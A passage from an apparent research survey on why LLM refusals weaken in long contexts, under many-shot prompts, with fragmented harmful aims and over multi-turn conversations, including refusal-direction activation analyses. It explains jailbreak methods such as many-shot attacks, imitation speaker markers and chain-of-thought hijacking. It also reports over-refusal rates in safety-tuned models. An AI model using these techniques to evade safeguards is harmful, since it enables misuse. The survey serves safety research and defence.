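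Harm scores also depended on when the model fetched the page. When Nawal and colleagues had the model fetch it for a harmless request and sent the harmful request only in the next turn, the mean harm score fell from 2.66 to 2.44. Adding an unrelated harmless turn before the usual combined request produced only about 35% of that reduction, so the extra turn is not the main reason for it. Their explanation is that a model is less likely to refuse a harmful request once it has started to act on it by fetching a page. DeepSeek-V3 showed the opposite pattern, and in the eight open models the timing of the fetch had much less effect than the subject of the page.

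### Length

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that shares its name with a separate training dataset, provides the broadest comparison of short and long inputs. Each of its 1,543 tasks pairs a text from the web with an instruction meant to provoke a harmful answer. The texts average 5,424 words. Sixteen models received each instruction alone, with the text before it, and with the text after it. Every model was less safe with the text, by 12 to 61 percentage points.

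Part of this gap comes from the scoring. A task with a long text counts as safe only if the model answers safely in both orders, whereas the short version needs only one safe answer. If each answer were independently safe with probability p, the score would fall from p to p² even if the long text had no effect. The table compares that prediction with the measured rates.

| Model | Safe, instruction alone | Predicted from scoring alone | Safe, with text |
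|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 80.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 88.4% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 54.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72.2% | 52.1% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.6% | 58.7% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 55.1% | 13.4% |

The scoring could account for most of the drop in Claude 3.5 Haiku but only 19 of the 61 points that Llama 3.1 8B lost. Even this probably overstates the effect of scoring, because a model's two answers to the same task will tend to agree.

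A harder problem is that some of the instructions need the text. Lu and colleagues' annotators wrote three instructions for each text, and the benchmark keeps the one most likely to lead to an unsafe answer. A model asked to summarise or rewrite something can hardly produce a harmful result with nothing to work on, whereas a question can more easily stand alone. With the text present, the models averaged 46.3% safe answers on question answering, but under 30% on each of four writing tasks, which included summarising and rewriting. Some of the overall gap therefore comes from giving the model harmful text to work on.

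In a smaller experiment, Lu and colleagues varied the length of the text directly. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini lost most of their safety within the first 500 words and changed little after that, while two Llama 3.1 models kept declining as the text grew. The shorter versions contained the paragraphs most relevant to the harmful topic, so the longer ones added less and less relevant text. This suggests that relevance affected the GPT models' safety more than length did.

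Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, paired each of 80 harmful requests with increasingly long harmless text on the same topic. As the text grew, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 23.7% to 58.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 23.7% to 42.5% for Qwen2.5 7B, and from 23% to 29% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Mistral 7B refused less and less, but its ASR fell from 58% to 54.5%, apparently because it became worse at carrying out the requests. Measuring ASR alone would have missed this drop in refusals.

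Long text on unrelated subjects seems to weaken refusals much less. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, placed 100 harmful requests at random points in books and ended each prompt with a neutral question about the inserted material. Averaged over 15 models, the share of safe responses fell only from 100% with no book text to 95% with 64,000 tokens of it. The one large drop was in Gemini 3 Flash, which fell to 55%. The definition of safety was lenient, since any answer short of full compliance counted as safe.

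### Position

Shah and colleagues also varied the position of the harmful request relative to a text of 20,000 tokens. ASR was highest when the request came before the text. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell steadily as the request moved towards the end. For Qwen2.5 7B, it was lowest when the request was in the first half, some way from the start, although the model also refused least often there. Qwen's ASR seems to have been low there because the model overlooked the request. A browsing agent built on GPT-4o was also less safe when the request came first, and Kim and colleagues found a similar order effect in batch prompts.

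Shah and colleagues suggest that safety data typically show a request followed immediately by a refusal, so a long text between the two departs from what the model learned. They also suggest that models give more weight to nearby tokens. Greater weight on nearby tokens cannot be the whole explanation, because it should weaken the influence of a request 20,000 tokens back as well as the tendency to refuse it, yet these models carried out such requests more often than any others. The conjecture about safety data fits better and is consistent with the single-question datasets that researchers have described. But Shah and colleagues tested finished models and did not examine their training data.

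An and colleagues' figures may understate the risk for systems that put the question before the documents, because their tests put it after, an order Shah and colleagues found safer. The LongSafety score combines both orders, so readers can't tell from the score which one failed.

### Aims that a model has to infer

In the other part of their experiment, Fu and colleagues removed the explicit request. They had a model split each harmful aim into two to four incomplete fragments, scattered these through the book text, and asked the same neutral question. No fragment stated the whole aim, so the tested model had to combine them to have a reason to refuse. The table shows the share of safe responses, averaged over three ways of linking the fragments.

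| Model | Explicit request, 64,000 tokens | Inferred aim, no book text | Inferred aim, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 85% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 81% | 52% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 98% | 91% | 40% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 100% | 44% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 35% | 15% |
| Average of 15 models | 95% | 55% | 42% |

On average, breaking up the request lowered scores by 45 points even without any book text, and adding 64,000 tokens of book text lowered them by another 13. Prompt length greatly affected some models, such as GPT-oss-120b, but Qwen3-Next-80B became safer in longer prompts. Newer models have replaced most of these, including the commercial ones in the table.

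The models could generally put the fragments together. When Fu and colleagues scattered harmless aims in the same way, the smaller GPT-oss-20b recovered them in 95% to 100% of cases, which is consistent with mismatched generalization. But the test changes more than arrangement, because the fragments use different words from the original request and mean the same thing only to a reader who draws the right inference.

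Giving the model more time to reason helped. In prompts of 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b gave safe responses to 12% of inferred aims at its lowest reasoning setting, 40% at the middle one and 63% at the highest. The written reasoning of GPT-oss-20b suggests that longer reasoning helped the model recognize harm. With 16,000 tokens of text, it combined the fragments without noting that the result was harmful in 73% of cases at the lowest setting and 13% at the highest. The model could therefore have refused in some of the cases where it didn't, but it had to identify the aim as harmful first.

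Fu and colleagues also tested two safety-tuned versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. The tuning methods are called SafePATH and STAR-1.

| Version | Safe, explicit request | Safe, inferred aim | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| SafePATH | 100% | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| STAR-1 | 100% | 55.0% | 36.4% |

Both tuned versions would have looked perfectly safe to a developer who tested only explicit requests, but when the model had to infer the aim, 18% of SafePATH's responses and 45% of STAR-1's were still unsafe. Over-refusal may also explain part of the improvement over the original model. Fu and colleagues could have measured how much by asking the tuned versions to recover scattered harmless aims, but they tested for over-refusal only on ordinary short prompts.

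Over-refusal on this scale can be avoided. *SafeSearch* (2025) reports that a search agent rewarded in training for helpfulness as well as safety refused less than 15% of the requests in a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful. The two studies used different benchmarks, so the size of the difference in refusal rates means little.

### Why related text has opposite effects

In long prompts, text related to the harmful request weakens refusals more than unrelated text does. Kim and colleagues point out that the opposite holds in batch prompts, where maths problems weakened refusals more than questions close to the harmful topic did.

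Lu and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison for long texts. For 400 instructions, they kept the text length constant and paired each instruction with its original text, a text about a different kind of harm, or random words. All four models were least safe with the original text, and the other two kinds of text had similar effects. The differences were large for the GPT-4o models and fairly small for the Llama 3.1 models. Shah and colleagues found the same order in Llama 3.1 8B, but their irrelevant text was web page code, so it differed in format as well as subject.

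The findings conflict mostly on unrelated material. Related documents and related questions both weaken refusals compared with the request alone. Off-topic pages left Nawal and colleagues' models about as safe as no page at all, but unrelated maths problems in a batch raised the share of harmful answers from almost zero to more than half.

One difference is how the model has to use the extra material. It can answer a list of maths problems and then treat the harmful question as the next item, but it can't use an article about birds to answer a question about weapons, and a prompt that restricts it to the article gives it a reason to stop. Kim and colleagues' batch prompts, by contrast, discouraged refusals. Tone may also contribute, since questions near a harmful topic sound more alarming than arithmetic. In Lu and colleagues' experiment the unrelated texts were about other harms, so they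 were presumably about as alarming as the related ones, and a difference in tone was less likely to hide an effect of topic.

These explanations are compatible with one another, and no published experiment separates them. An experiment could do so by varying the form and the subject of the extra material independently. For the request to forge a prescription, the related material could be about how pharmacies work and the unrelated material about school arithmetic. Each subject would appear both as passages to read and as questions to answer, with the same facts and the same number of tokens. Each of these four combinations would be tested with the harmful request first and with it last, which makes eight versions. All of them would carry the same instructions, which would neither discourage refusals nor confine the model to the supplied text. The baseline would be the request with those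 instructions and no extra material.

Harmless questions in the same places would serve as controls. With success rates near 50%, detecting a ten-point difference between two versions takes about 400 requests per version. Detecting a ten-point difference between the effect of relatedness for passages and its effect for questions takes about 800 per version, or fewer if every request appears in all eight versions.

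If unrelated questions still did far more damage than unrelated passages once the instructions matched, the likely cause would be having to answer the neighbouring material. If the two had similar effects, the conflict would have come from the instructions. Testing the effect of tone would require a further comparison between related material that sounds alarming and related material that doesn't.

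## Many worked examples before the request

The shots in a many-shot prompt show an assistant complying with harmful requests, unlike documents or neighbouring questions, so the Bayesian account predicts that refusals weaken as shots accumulate. The main question for anyone assembling safety data is whether training can stop this weakening or only delay it.

### A power law in the number of shots

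*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of how the effect grows with the number of shots. On requests in four categories, which included deception and violent or hateful content, Claude 2.0 gave no harmful answers with five shots but gave them consistently with 256. The rate of harmful answers had not levelled off at about 70,000 tokens. On yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, around 128 shots were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, all since replaced by newer models, adopt the harmful answers.

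At low shot counts, harmful answers are too rare to count reliably, so Anil and colleagues also measured the NLL of fixed harmful answers. Averaged over many requests, it followed a power law:

average NLL after n shots = C × n^(−α) + K

K is the value the NLL approaches as the number of shots grows without limit. If K is zero, NLL plotted against shots on log-log axes is a straight line. The exponent α is the steepness of that line and measures how quickly the examples take effect. The intercept, where the line starts, depends on C. Anil and colleagues interpret it as the model's resistance when the prompt has no examples, but strictly it is the value after one shot, because the formula has no finite value at n = 0.

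The table shows the NLL for invented values of C and α, with K set to zero, and the corresponding probability of the harmful answer in brackets.

| Shots | C = 16, α = 0.5 | C = 32, α = 0.5 | C = 16, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 (0.00001%) | 32 (almost zero) | 16 (0.00001%) |
| 16 | 4 (1.8%) | 8 (0.03%) | 8 (0.03%) |
| 64 | 2 (14%) | 4 (1.8%) | 5.7 (0.3%) |
| 256 | 1 (37%) | 2 (14%) | 4 (1.8%) |
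| 1,024 | 0.5 (61%) | 1 (37%) | 2.8 (5.9%) |

Rearranging the formula gives the number of shots needed to bring the NLL down to a chosen level L:

n = (C / L)^(1/α)

The first model needs 256 shots to reach an NLL of 1. Doubling C raises this to 1,024, while halving α raises it to 65,536. If α were zero, extra examples would have no effect. Raising K would also give lasting protection, since a K of 7 would keep the probability below 0.1% however long the prompt became.

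These are probabilities of one particular answer, so the attack success rate (ASR) can be much higher. Some of the fall in NLL may come from the model picking up the style of the examples, since the examples and the scored answers came from the same source in most experiments. But style matters little for yes-or-no questions, and those followed a power law too.

Performance on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, also followed a power law in the number of examples. Anil and colleagues suspect that models learn from harmful and harmless examples through the same mechanism, in which case a defence that stops a model learning from harmful examples might also stop it learning from useful ones. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents and needed fewer examples.

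### Training that raised only the intercept

Anil and colleagues tracked the curve while a model went through ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training raised the intercept but barely changed the exponent, which is the difference between the first and second columns of the table. Harmful answers became less likely after a few shots, but adding more shots made them likely again. This agrees with Arora and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning mostly changes a model's prior.

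Ordinary safety data might contain too few many-shot prompts, so Anil and colleagues added some. For SFT, they wrote harmless answers to prompts with up to ten harmful shots, then tested the model on prompts with up to 30 shots. For reinforcement learning, they replaced the usual safety prompts with many-shot prompts of up to ten shots. In both cases the intercept rose again and the exponent hardly changed, even when many-shot prompts made up half of the reinforcement learning mix.

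A higher intercept can be enough to stop the attack if the model's context window (the longest input it accepts) is short. In the invented example, doubling C moves the 37% point from 256 shots to 1,024. At 125 tokens per shot, 1,024 shots would fill a window of 128,000 tokens. Anil and colleagues agree but warn that combining the examples with another kind of attack lowers the intercept again, which sharply reduces the number of shots needed.

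Anil and colleagues also found that changing how the prompt labelled its speakers altered the intercept but not the slope, and seemed to make the examples more effective. They suggest that the relabelled prompts lay outside the safety data, where mismatched generalization would predict weaker refusals. When they varied the topics, examples about discrimination alone did not get Claude 2.0 to answer requests about deception, but examples from every category except deception worked as well as examples that included it. A developer building safety data therefore can't assume that the examples in a many-shot prompt will be about the same subject as its final request.

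### Training that flattened the slope

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion. Ackerman and Panickssery, who had also worked on the earlier study, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot prompts in which the assistant answers harmful requests until the last one, which it refuses. In others, the assistant insults the user until the last exchange, where it answers politely. The rest were ordinary conversations and a few number puzzles that a model can solve only by learning from examples in the prompt. For the many-shot prompts, they trained the model only on the proper final answer, not on the harmful ones before it.

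The training prompts had 8 to 49 shots for harmful requests and 8 to 65 for insults. Ackerman and Panickssery measured NLL at 0 to 48 shots, using new examples from the two training collections and examples from two collections not used in training. They also had two other models judge 100 answers per collection at the highest shot count, which was 28 for Harmful3 and 48 for the rest. The table shows the share of answers the judges considered inappropriate, with a range where they disagreed.

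| Test collection | Used in training | Before | After | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful1 | Yes, other examples | 44–46% | 2% | −0.011 |
| Insults | Yes, other examples | 96–97% | 0–3% | +0.001 |
| Harmful2 | No | 29% | 1% | +0.010 |
| Harmful3 | No | 21–22% | 4% | +0.002 |

The slope is the change in the logarithm of the NLL per token each time the number of shots doubles. Before the training, the slope for insults was −0.013. Afterwards, only Harmful1 still had a negative slope, so on the other three collections more shots no longer made the harmful answer more likely. The training used no data from two of those three, so the model had not merely memorised the subjects it was trained on.

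After the training, the model refused significantly fewer of 200 harmless requests that look harmful than the original did, and it refused truly harmful requests at least as often. It also did as well as before on a pattern task with up to 64 examples, which is evidence that such a defence need not damage useful learning. However, its style got worse. In long harmless conversations, judges who saw both models' replies preferred the original's more than twice as often as the tuned model's. The over-refusal test used only single requests, so it does not show whether the tuned model would refuse a harmless request at the end of a series of harmful exchanges.

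Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference between their result and the earlier one to variety in their training prompts. Half of their many-shot examples replaced the standard markers between speakers with imitations, which an attacker would need if a service stripped out the real ones. They report that without those examples, the tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. If they are right, variety in format affects whether the slope flattens, and a developer could add it with little effort.

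Anil and colleagues also tested prompts three times as long as those in their SFT data, while Ackerman and Panickssery never tested beyond their training lengths. That can't fully explain their different results, because an unchanged exponent means the NLL kept falling even between one and ten shots, a range the earlier training had covered. The starting models also differed. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, note that Meta had already reported using SFT to strengthen Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery were therefore probably adding to existing many-shot training, and Meta's own data had not prevented failures at 48 shots.

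To settle the dispute, an experimenter could train two copies of one model on prompts of up to ten shots, varying the speaker markers for only one copy, and then test both on prompts of several hundred shots.

### A predicted failure inside the context window

Ackerman and Panickssery also estimated how many shots it would take for the tuned model to start failing on Harmful1. They judged that harmful answers to these requests begin to appear when the NLL per token falls to about 1, and projected that the tuned model would reach that level at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. They treated this as out of reach because it exceeds the model's context window, which they gave as 8,192 tokens.

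That figure is wrong, because Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) gives the 8B model a window of 128,000 tokens. The predicted failure therefore lies about a quarter of the way into the window. The tests that Ackerman and Panickssery describe as reaching the full window covered about a sixteenth of it.

The projection is also very imprecise. In the published figures, the line for Harmful1 starts at 0.10 and falls by 0.011 with each doubling. It reaches zero, the logarithm of 1, after about nine doublings, or 550 shots. Given the slope's margin of error, it could reach zero anywhere from about 200 to 2,200 shots. At 125 tokens per shot, the context window holds about 1,000 shots. The threshold is also uncertain. When prompts used imitation markers, the original model's NLL had already dropped below 1 at 48 shots, yet 99% of its answers were appropriate.

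For the other three collections, a straight extrapolation predicts no failure at any length, but it would have to hold for twenty times as many shots as anyone tested. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that if longer prompts did restore the failure, training on longer examples might fix it. They showed that a modest amount of data can nearly eliminate failures at the lengths it covers, but their experiment did not test whether that protection transfers to much longer prompts.

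### Length or content

The power law in shots could partly be an effect of prompt length. To separate the two, Kim, Lee and colleagues filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with different kinds of material. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on 50 harmful requests that models had refused when the requests appeared alone.

Harmless exchanges raised ASR about as much as harmful ones, and in the Llama models they raised it more. Repeating a single exchange hundreds of times raised ASR more in the Llama models than a varied set of harmful exchanges did. Meaningless text also raised it more than the varied set in Llama 3.1. When Kim, Lee and colleagues filled the same context length with 128, 512 or 2,048 exchanges, ASR depended mainly on the length and much less on the number of exchanges. Changing the topic also made little difference. They conclude that context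 length is the primary factor.

The main weakness of this conclusion is that almost all these comparisons began with an instruction designed to weaken refusals, so they mostly show how filler affects a refusal that a competing objective has already weakened. Under a neutral instruction, the models largely resisted harmful examples until the prompt approached its maximum length. Under the adverse instruction, ASR peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, then fell, and rose again near the limit. This pattern doesn't fit a power law, in which every added shot makes a harmful answer more likely. ASR may have dipped because the instruction came first, so a longer prompt put more text between it and the request.

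Length seems to matter less in tests without such an instruction. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, for example, found that adding unrelated book text barely reduced the average share of safe responses to explicit requests. Shah and colleagues, however, found that lengthening a harmless text could raise ASR more than retrying a short prompt using the same amount of computation. Their text was on the same topic as the request, so its content may have contributed.

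Length alone also doesn't easily explain the topic experiment by Anil and colleagues, in which diverse examples succeeded but the same number of narrow ones failed. Kim, Lee and colleagues found no such advantage for diverse examples. They suggest this is because their examples came from public datasets, while Anil and colleagues had a model write new ones. If new examples are more effective than published ones, then content matters as well as length, and a test that reuses well-known examples could make a model look safer than it is.

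Their most interesting result for safety data comes from comparing Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. Before tuning, harmful examples raised ASR and harmless ones did not, as one would expect if the model were learning from what the examples demonstrate. After tuning, the pattern reversed, and the model resisted harmful examples better than the base model but was more vulnerable after harmless ones.

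A coverage gap could produce this reversal. If Meta's many-shot safety data contained only harmful examples, the model may have learned to refuse after a run of harmful exchanges but not after a run of harmless ones. Alternatively, instruction tuning may make a model more inclined to answer whatever follows a series of helpful replies, though this would not explain the effect of meaningless text, which contains no helpful replies. Retraining the base model on refusals that follow harmless exchanges, then testing it with both kinds of filler, would help distinguish the explanations.

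Current evidence suggests that the content of the examples explains most of the effect in the models Anil and colleagues tested. Prompt length matters mainly near a model's limit, or when other instructions in the prompt already work against refusal. To cover many-shot prompts in safety training, developers should therefore include long prompts with harmless examples as well as harmful ones.

### Low rates on recent commercial models

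By 2026, standard many-shot prompts had largely stopped working on commercial models. In April 2026, as part of their study of batch prompts, Kim and colleagues ran a 128-shot attack on GPT-5.3-Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The attack success rate (ASR) was between 0% and 4% on both sets of harmful questions. The developers may have added many-shot prompts to their safety data, but these results don't show whether they did or whether that solved the problem.

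However, the same attack had an ASR of 0% on the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B, the model that gave inappropriate answers to 44–46% of the Harmful1 requests after only 48 shots. The attack may have been too weak to reveal a vulnerability. Its 128 examples totaled 5,606 tokens (about 44 each), compared with up to 70,000 in the 2024 study. The examples and test questions also came from different collections, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery drew both from the same one. Their requests may also have been milder. A low rate on a new model would be more convincing if the same prompts had first succeeded on a model with a known weakness.

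*Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) comes closer to meeting that condition, though it used only a few examples per prompt. On average, its attempts succeeded about 15% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 14% on GPT-4o, but between 0% and 4% on eight models from the GPT-5 series. Because the attempts sometimes worked on the older models, the drop is better evidence of real progress. But the test covered only five harmful requests, and on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 at least one attempt succeeded for three of the five. No attempt succeeded on GPT-5, so the models released after it were not uniformly safer.

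If the improvement is real, it may come from targeted training, from filters the developers placed around the model, or from the model becoming more wary of any prompt full of alarming text. A filter that checks answers for harmful content is a less likely explanation, because it should also have caught the harmful answers to batch prompts, which often succeeded on the same three models.

An input filter fits the evidence better. A prompt with 128 harmful exchanges is easy to spot, whereas guard models missed most of the harmful questions that Kim and colleagues hid among harmless ones. Developers could already defend against many-shot prompts without retraining in 2024. When Anil and colleagues put warnings before and after a 205-shot prompt, the attack success rate fell from 61% to 2%. Adding examples of refusals at the start lowered it only to 54%. A company could insert the warnings without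 users noticing, and an outside tester would see the same low attack success rate as after successful safety training.

A model does not seem to need strong general safeguards to resist many-shot attacks. Gemini 3 Flash had an ASR of at most 0.3% under the 128-shot attack, but another published attack in the same comparison succeeded on 85% of the JailbreakBench questions. Protection also varies widely between companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) searched for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those searches did not focus on many-shot prompts, so they give no direct evidence on whether the developers included such prompts in training.

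Outside testers could learn more by ending a many-shot prompt with a harmless request. If the service refused it, either a filter or the model would be reacting to the examples. If the service answered the harmless request but refused a harmful one in the same place, targeted training would be a more likely explanation. Developers could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing how many many-shot prompts their safety data contain, how long those prompts are, and whether any of them use harmless examples.

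## Measurements inside the model

Refusal rates show that a new arrangement weakens refusals, but not why. The model may no longer detect that the request is harmful, or it may detect the harm and answer anyway. Researchers try to distinguish these cases by examining activations, the numbers a model computes for each token at each layer.

### Finding a refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, each of them a single request in the usual chat template. They recorded activations at the template tokens after the instruction, where the model has read the whole request and not yet started its reply. For every layer and every one of these tokens, they then computed

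r = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts

This produced many candidate directions, and the researchers kept the one that did best in two tests on further prompts. One test adds the candidate direction r to the activations for a harmless request and checks whether the model now refuses. The other removes the component along r from the activations for a harmful request and checks whether the model stops refusing. In each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, a single direction passed both tests. With the direction added, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

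Without these tests, r could reflect any difference between the two sets of prompts, such as style. The tests show that r influences refusal, but other directions may too. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found several distinct directions that controlled safety refusals about equally well.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) only partly reproduced the original result in *Behavior Beyond Text*. Removing the direction made three of their five models refuse less, but made Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 27B refuse more. The results may differ partly because Gupta and Saha's team chose the layer where the two averages differed most, whereas Arditi and colleagues chose theirs by the effect on behaviour.

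### What a projection measures

The projection of an activation onto the refusal direction is a single number that says how far the activation extends that way. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the average activation is (4, 6) for harmful prompts and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Then r = (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8). The projection of any activation (a, b) is

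0.6a + 0.8b

Removing the direction from (4, 6) means subtracting 7.2 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (−0.32, 0.24), whose projection onto the direction is zero. Some studies instead report the cosine, which is the projection divided by the length of the activation.

| Activation | Projection | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful average (4, 6) | 7.2 | 1.00 |
| Harmless average (1, 2) | 2.2 | 0.98 |
| New prompt A (2, 4) | 4.4 | 0.98 |
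| New prompt B (6, 1) | 4.4 | 0.72 |

Prompts A and B have the same projection, a little under halfway from the harmless average to the harmful one. But A lies close to the line between the two averages and B lies far from it, a difference the projection doesn't measure. A long document or a conversation could easily move activations away from that line in ways that single questions never did, and a projection of 4.4 might then mean something else. Another problem with the cosine is that it falls whenever the rest of the activation grows, even if the refusal component stays the same.

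The projection is also not specific to harm. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions the model could not answer. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. If a prompt restricts a model to the documents it is given, a strong projection could therefore simply mean that the documents lack the answer.

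### Recognising harm and refusing

Arditi and colleagues' extraction can't distinguish recognising harm from refusing, because the models refused nearly all the harmful prompts and answered the harmless ones. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) added harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

When the model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the last token of the request resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the template, just before the reply, they resembled those for other accepted requests. Zhao and colleagues therefore extracted a harmfulness direction at the earlier token and a refusal direction at the later one. In Llama 2, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

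Zhao and colleagues then asked models whether a request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", which is good evidence that this direction affects how the model judges harm. Adding the refusal direction left the answer at "No", so they concluded that it had not changed the judgement.

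That second conclusion is weaker. A reader commenting on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a LessWrong post about the same work, pointed out that "No" is an answer here, not a refusal. According to the researchers' slides, adding the refusal direction to a harmful request also produces "No". If the direction pushes the model towards "No" regardless of the request, an unchanged "No" gives no information about the model's judgement of harm.

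The two signals may also come from different stages of training. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, used Ai2's published checkpoints to compare Olmo 3 7B before and after post-training. The directions that track moral content had a cosine of about 0.76 with their earlier versions, but the refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155, so most of it was new after post-training. This fits mismatched generalization well, since harm recognition that comes from pretraining should survive more changes in input structure than refusal does. However, the evidence for this order comes from one small model.

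### Drift with the number of shots

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed between 1 and 16 harmful exchanges before a fixed harmful request. They plotted the activation at the end of the prompt on a two-dimensional map fitted to harmful and harmless requests shown alone. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the activation was among the harmful requests with one exchange and among the harmless ones with 16. The positions for 2, 4 and 8 exchanges fell between these in order.

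A gradual drift is consistent with the smooth curves Anil and colleagues measured for the probability of harmful answers. But it doesn't show whether the model stopped recognising the harm, because the harmful requests on the map are also the ones that models refuse. A model that still recognised the harm but was about to comply could produce the same drift. Repeating the measurement after 16 harmless exchanges would show how much of the drift comes from the examples' content and how much from the longer prompt.

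Chen and colleagues explain the drift by treating each example as a small step of fine-tuning on harmful data. For N examples, they approximate the shift in the request's activation as

shift ≈ −(η / N) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

where η is a step size and gᵢ is the contribution of example i. Because the sum is divided by N, the shift is an average. Sixteen equally effective examples would move the activation no further than one, unless η itself grows with the number of examples. The formula as it stands therefore doesn't explain the accumulation that it was meant to explain.

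Their defence adds one fixed example, a harmful question followed by a refusal, after the user's request. They report that it substantially reduces attack success rates on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two open models without harming ordinary performance. They say the example pulls the request's activation back towards the harmful region. In models like Llama, this can't happen at the request's own tokens, because later text never alters earlier activations. The example can only affect what follows it, including the start of the reply, and the model may simply be imitating the refusal it has just processed. The example's position may matter, because refusals at the start of a many-shot prompt helped only slightly in Anil and colleagues' tests.

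A model's own reasoning can have an effect similar to adding shots. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-14B's refusal projection for harmful requests fell as the reasoning text grew from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens, while its projection for harmless requests barely changed.

### The state of a conversation

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, measured the refusal projection in Llama 3 8B during conversations that led towards a harmful request. At the last layer, it was 2.35 when the request was asked directly, 0.13 after the first turn, 0.08 after the second and −0.008 after the third. They describe this as a steady decay caused by the model's own earlier replies. However, about 94% of the fall came with the first turn, which also reworded and reframed the request.

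They also note that harmless conversations about technical subjects or fiction have low projections, so a developer can't treat a low projection as an alarm.

Their experiments that changed the conversation history but kept the final message the same are stronger evidence that earlier turns affect refusal. Compliance fell when they shuffled the earlier turns, shortened the history or inserted a refusal. Inserted refusals had the greatest effect late in the conversation or in place of the opening turn. This agrees with Wolf and colleagues' theorem, in which a model's earlier refusals make later ones more likely. The effect of order is evidence against a simple Bayesian learner, although shuffling may also make the conversation less coherent. The experiments don't show that the refusal direction carries the effect of the history.

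In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues took five conversations that ended in a harmful answer and gave Llama 3 8B the same answer with increasing amounts of the conversation before it, starting with only the last user message, then the last two turns, and so on. A classifier trained on single-turn exchanges used the model's activations to label each token of the answer as harmful or not. It was 99.7% accurate on new single-turn examples. As the model received more of the conversation, the classifier labelled fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful, usually with a sharp drop when the second turn was added.

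The same thing happened in a version of the model that other researchers had hardened by disrupting its internal processing of harmful content. Automated multi-turn attacks succeeded against that version 54.2% of the time, compared with an average of 3.8% for single-turn attacks in the earlier research. Packing the conversation into one user message produced nearly identical activations, so the markers between turns seem to matter little. Ha and colleagues' results with merged prompts also suggest this.

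Husieva and Alvarez (2026) concluded in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* that models continue to recognise the harm, although the preceding results, taken at face value, suggest otherwise. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with three automated attack methods. Activations at the end of the user's message separated harmful conversations from harmless ones more clearly in later turns than in early ones. The direction that separated them was only weakly aligned with the direction that distinguished successful attacks from failed ones.

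Both findings could be correct because the studies measured different things. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether an answer fell on the harmful side of a boundary set by single-turn data. Husieva and Alvarez tested whether harmful conversations scored higher than harmless ones, whatever the scores were. Suppose a conversation lowers the typical harm score from 7 to 3 for harmful requests and from 2 to 1 for harmless ones. The two groups remain easy to separate, but a model that learned from single questions to refuse only above 5 will refuse neither. It would still represent the harm, but its refusal threshold would be too high for conversations.

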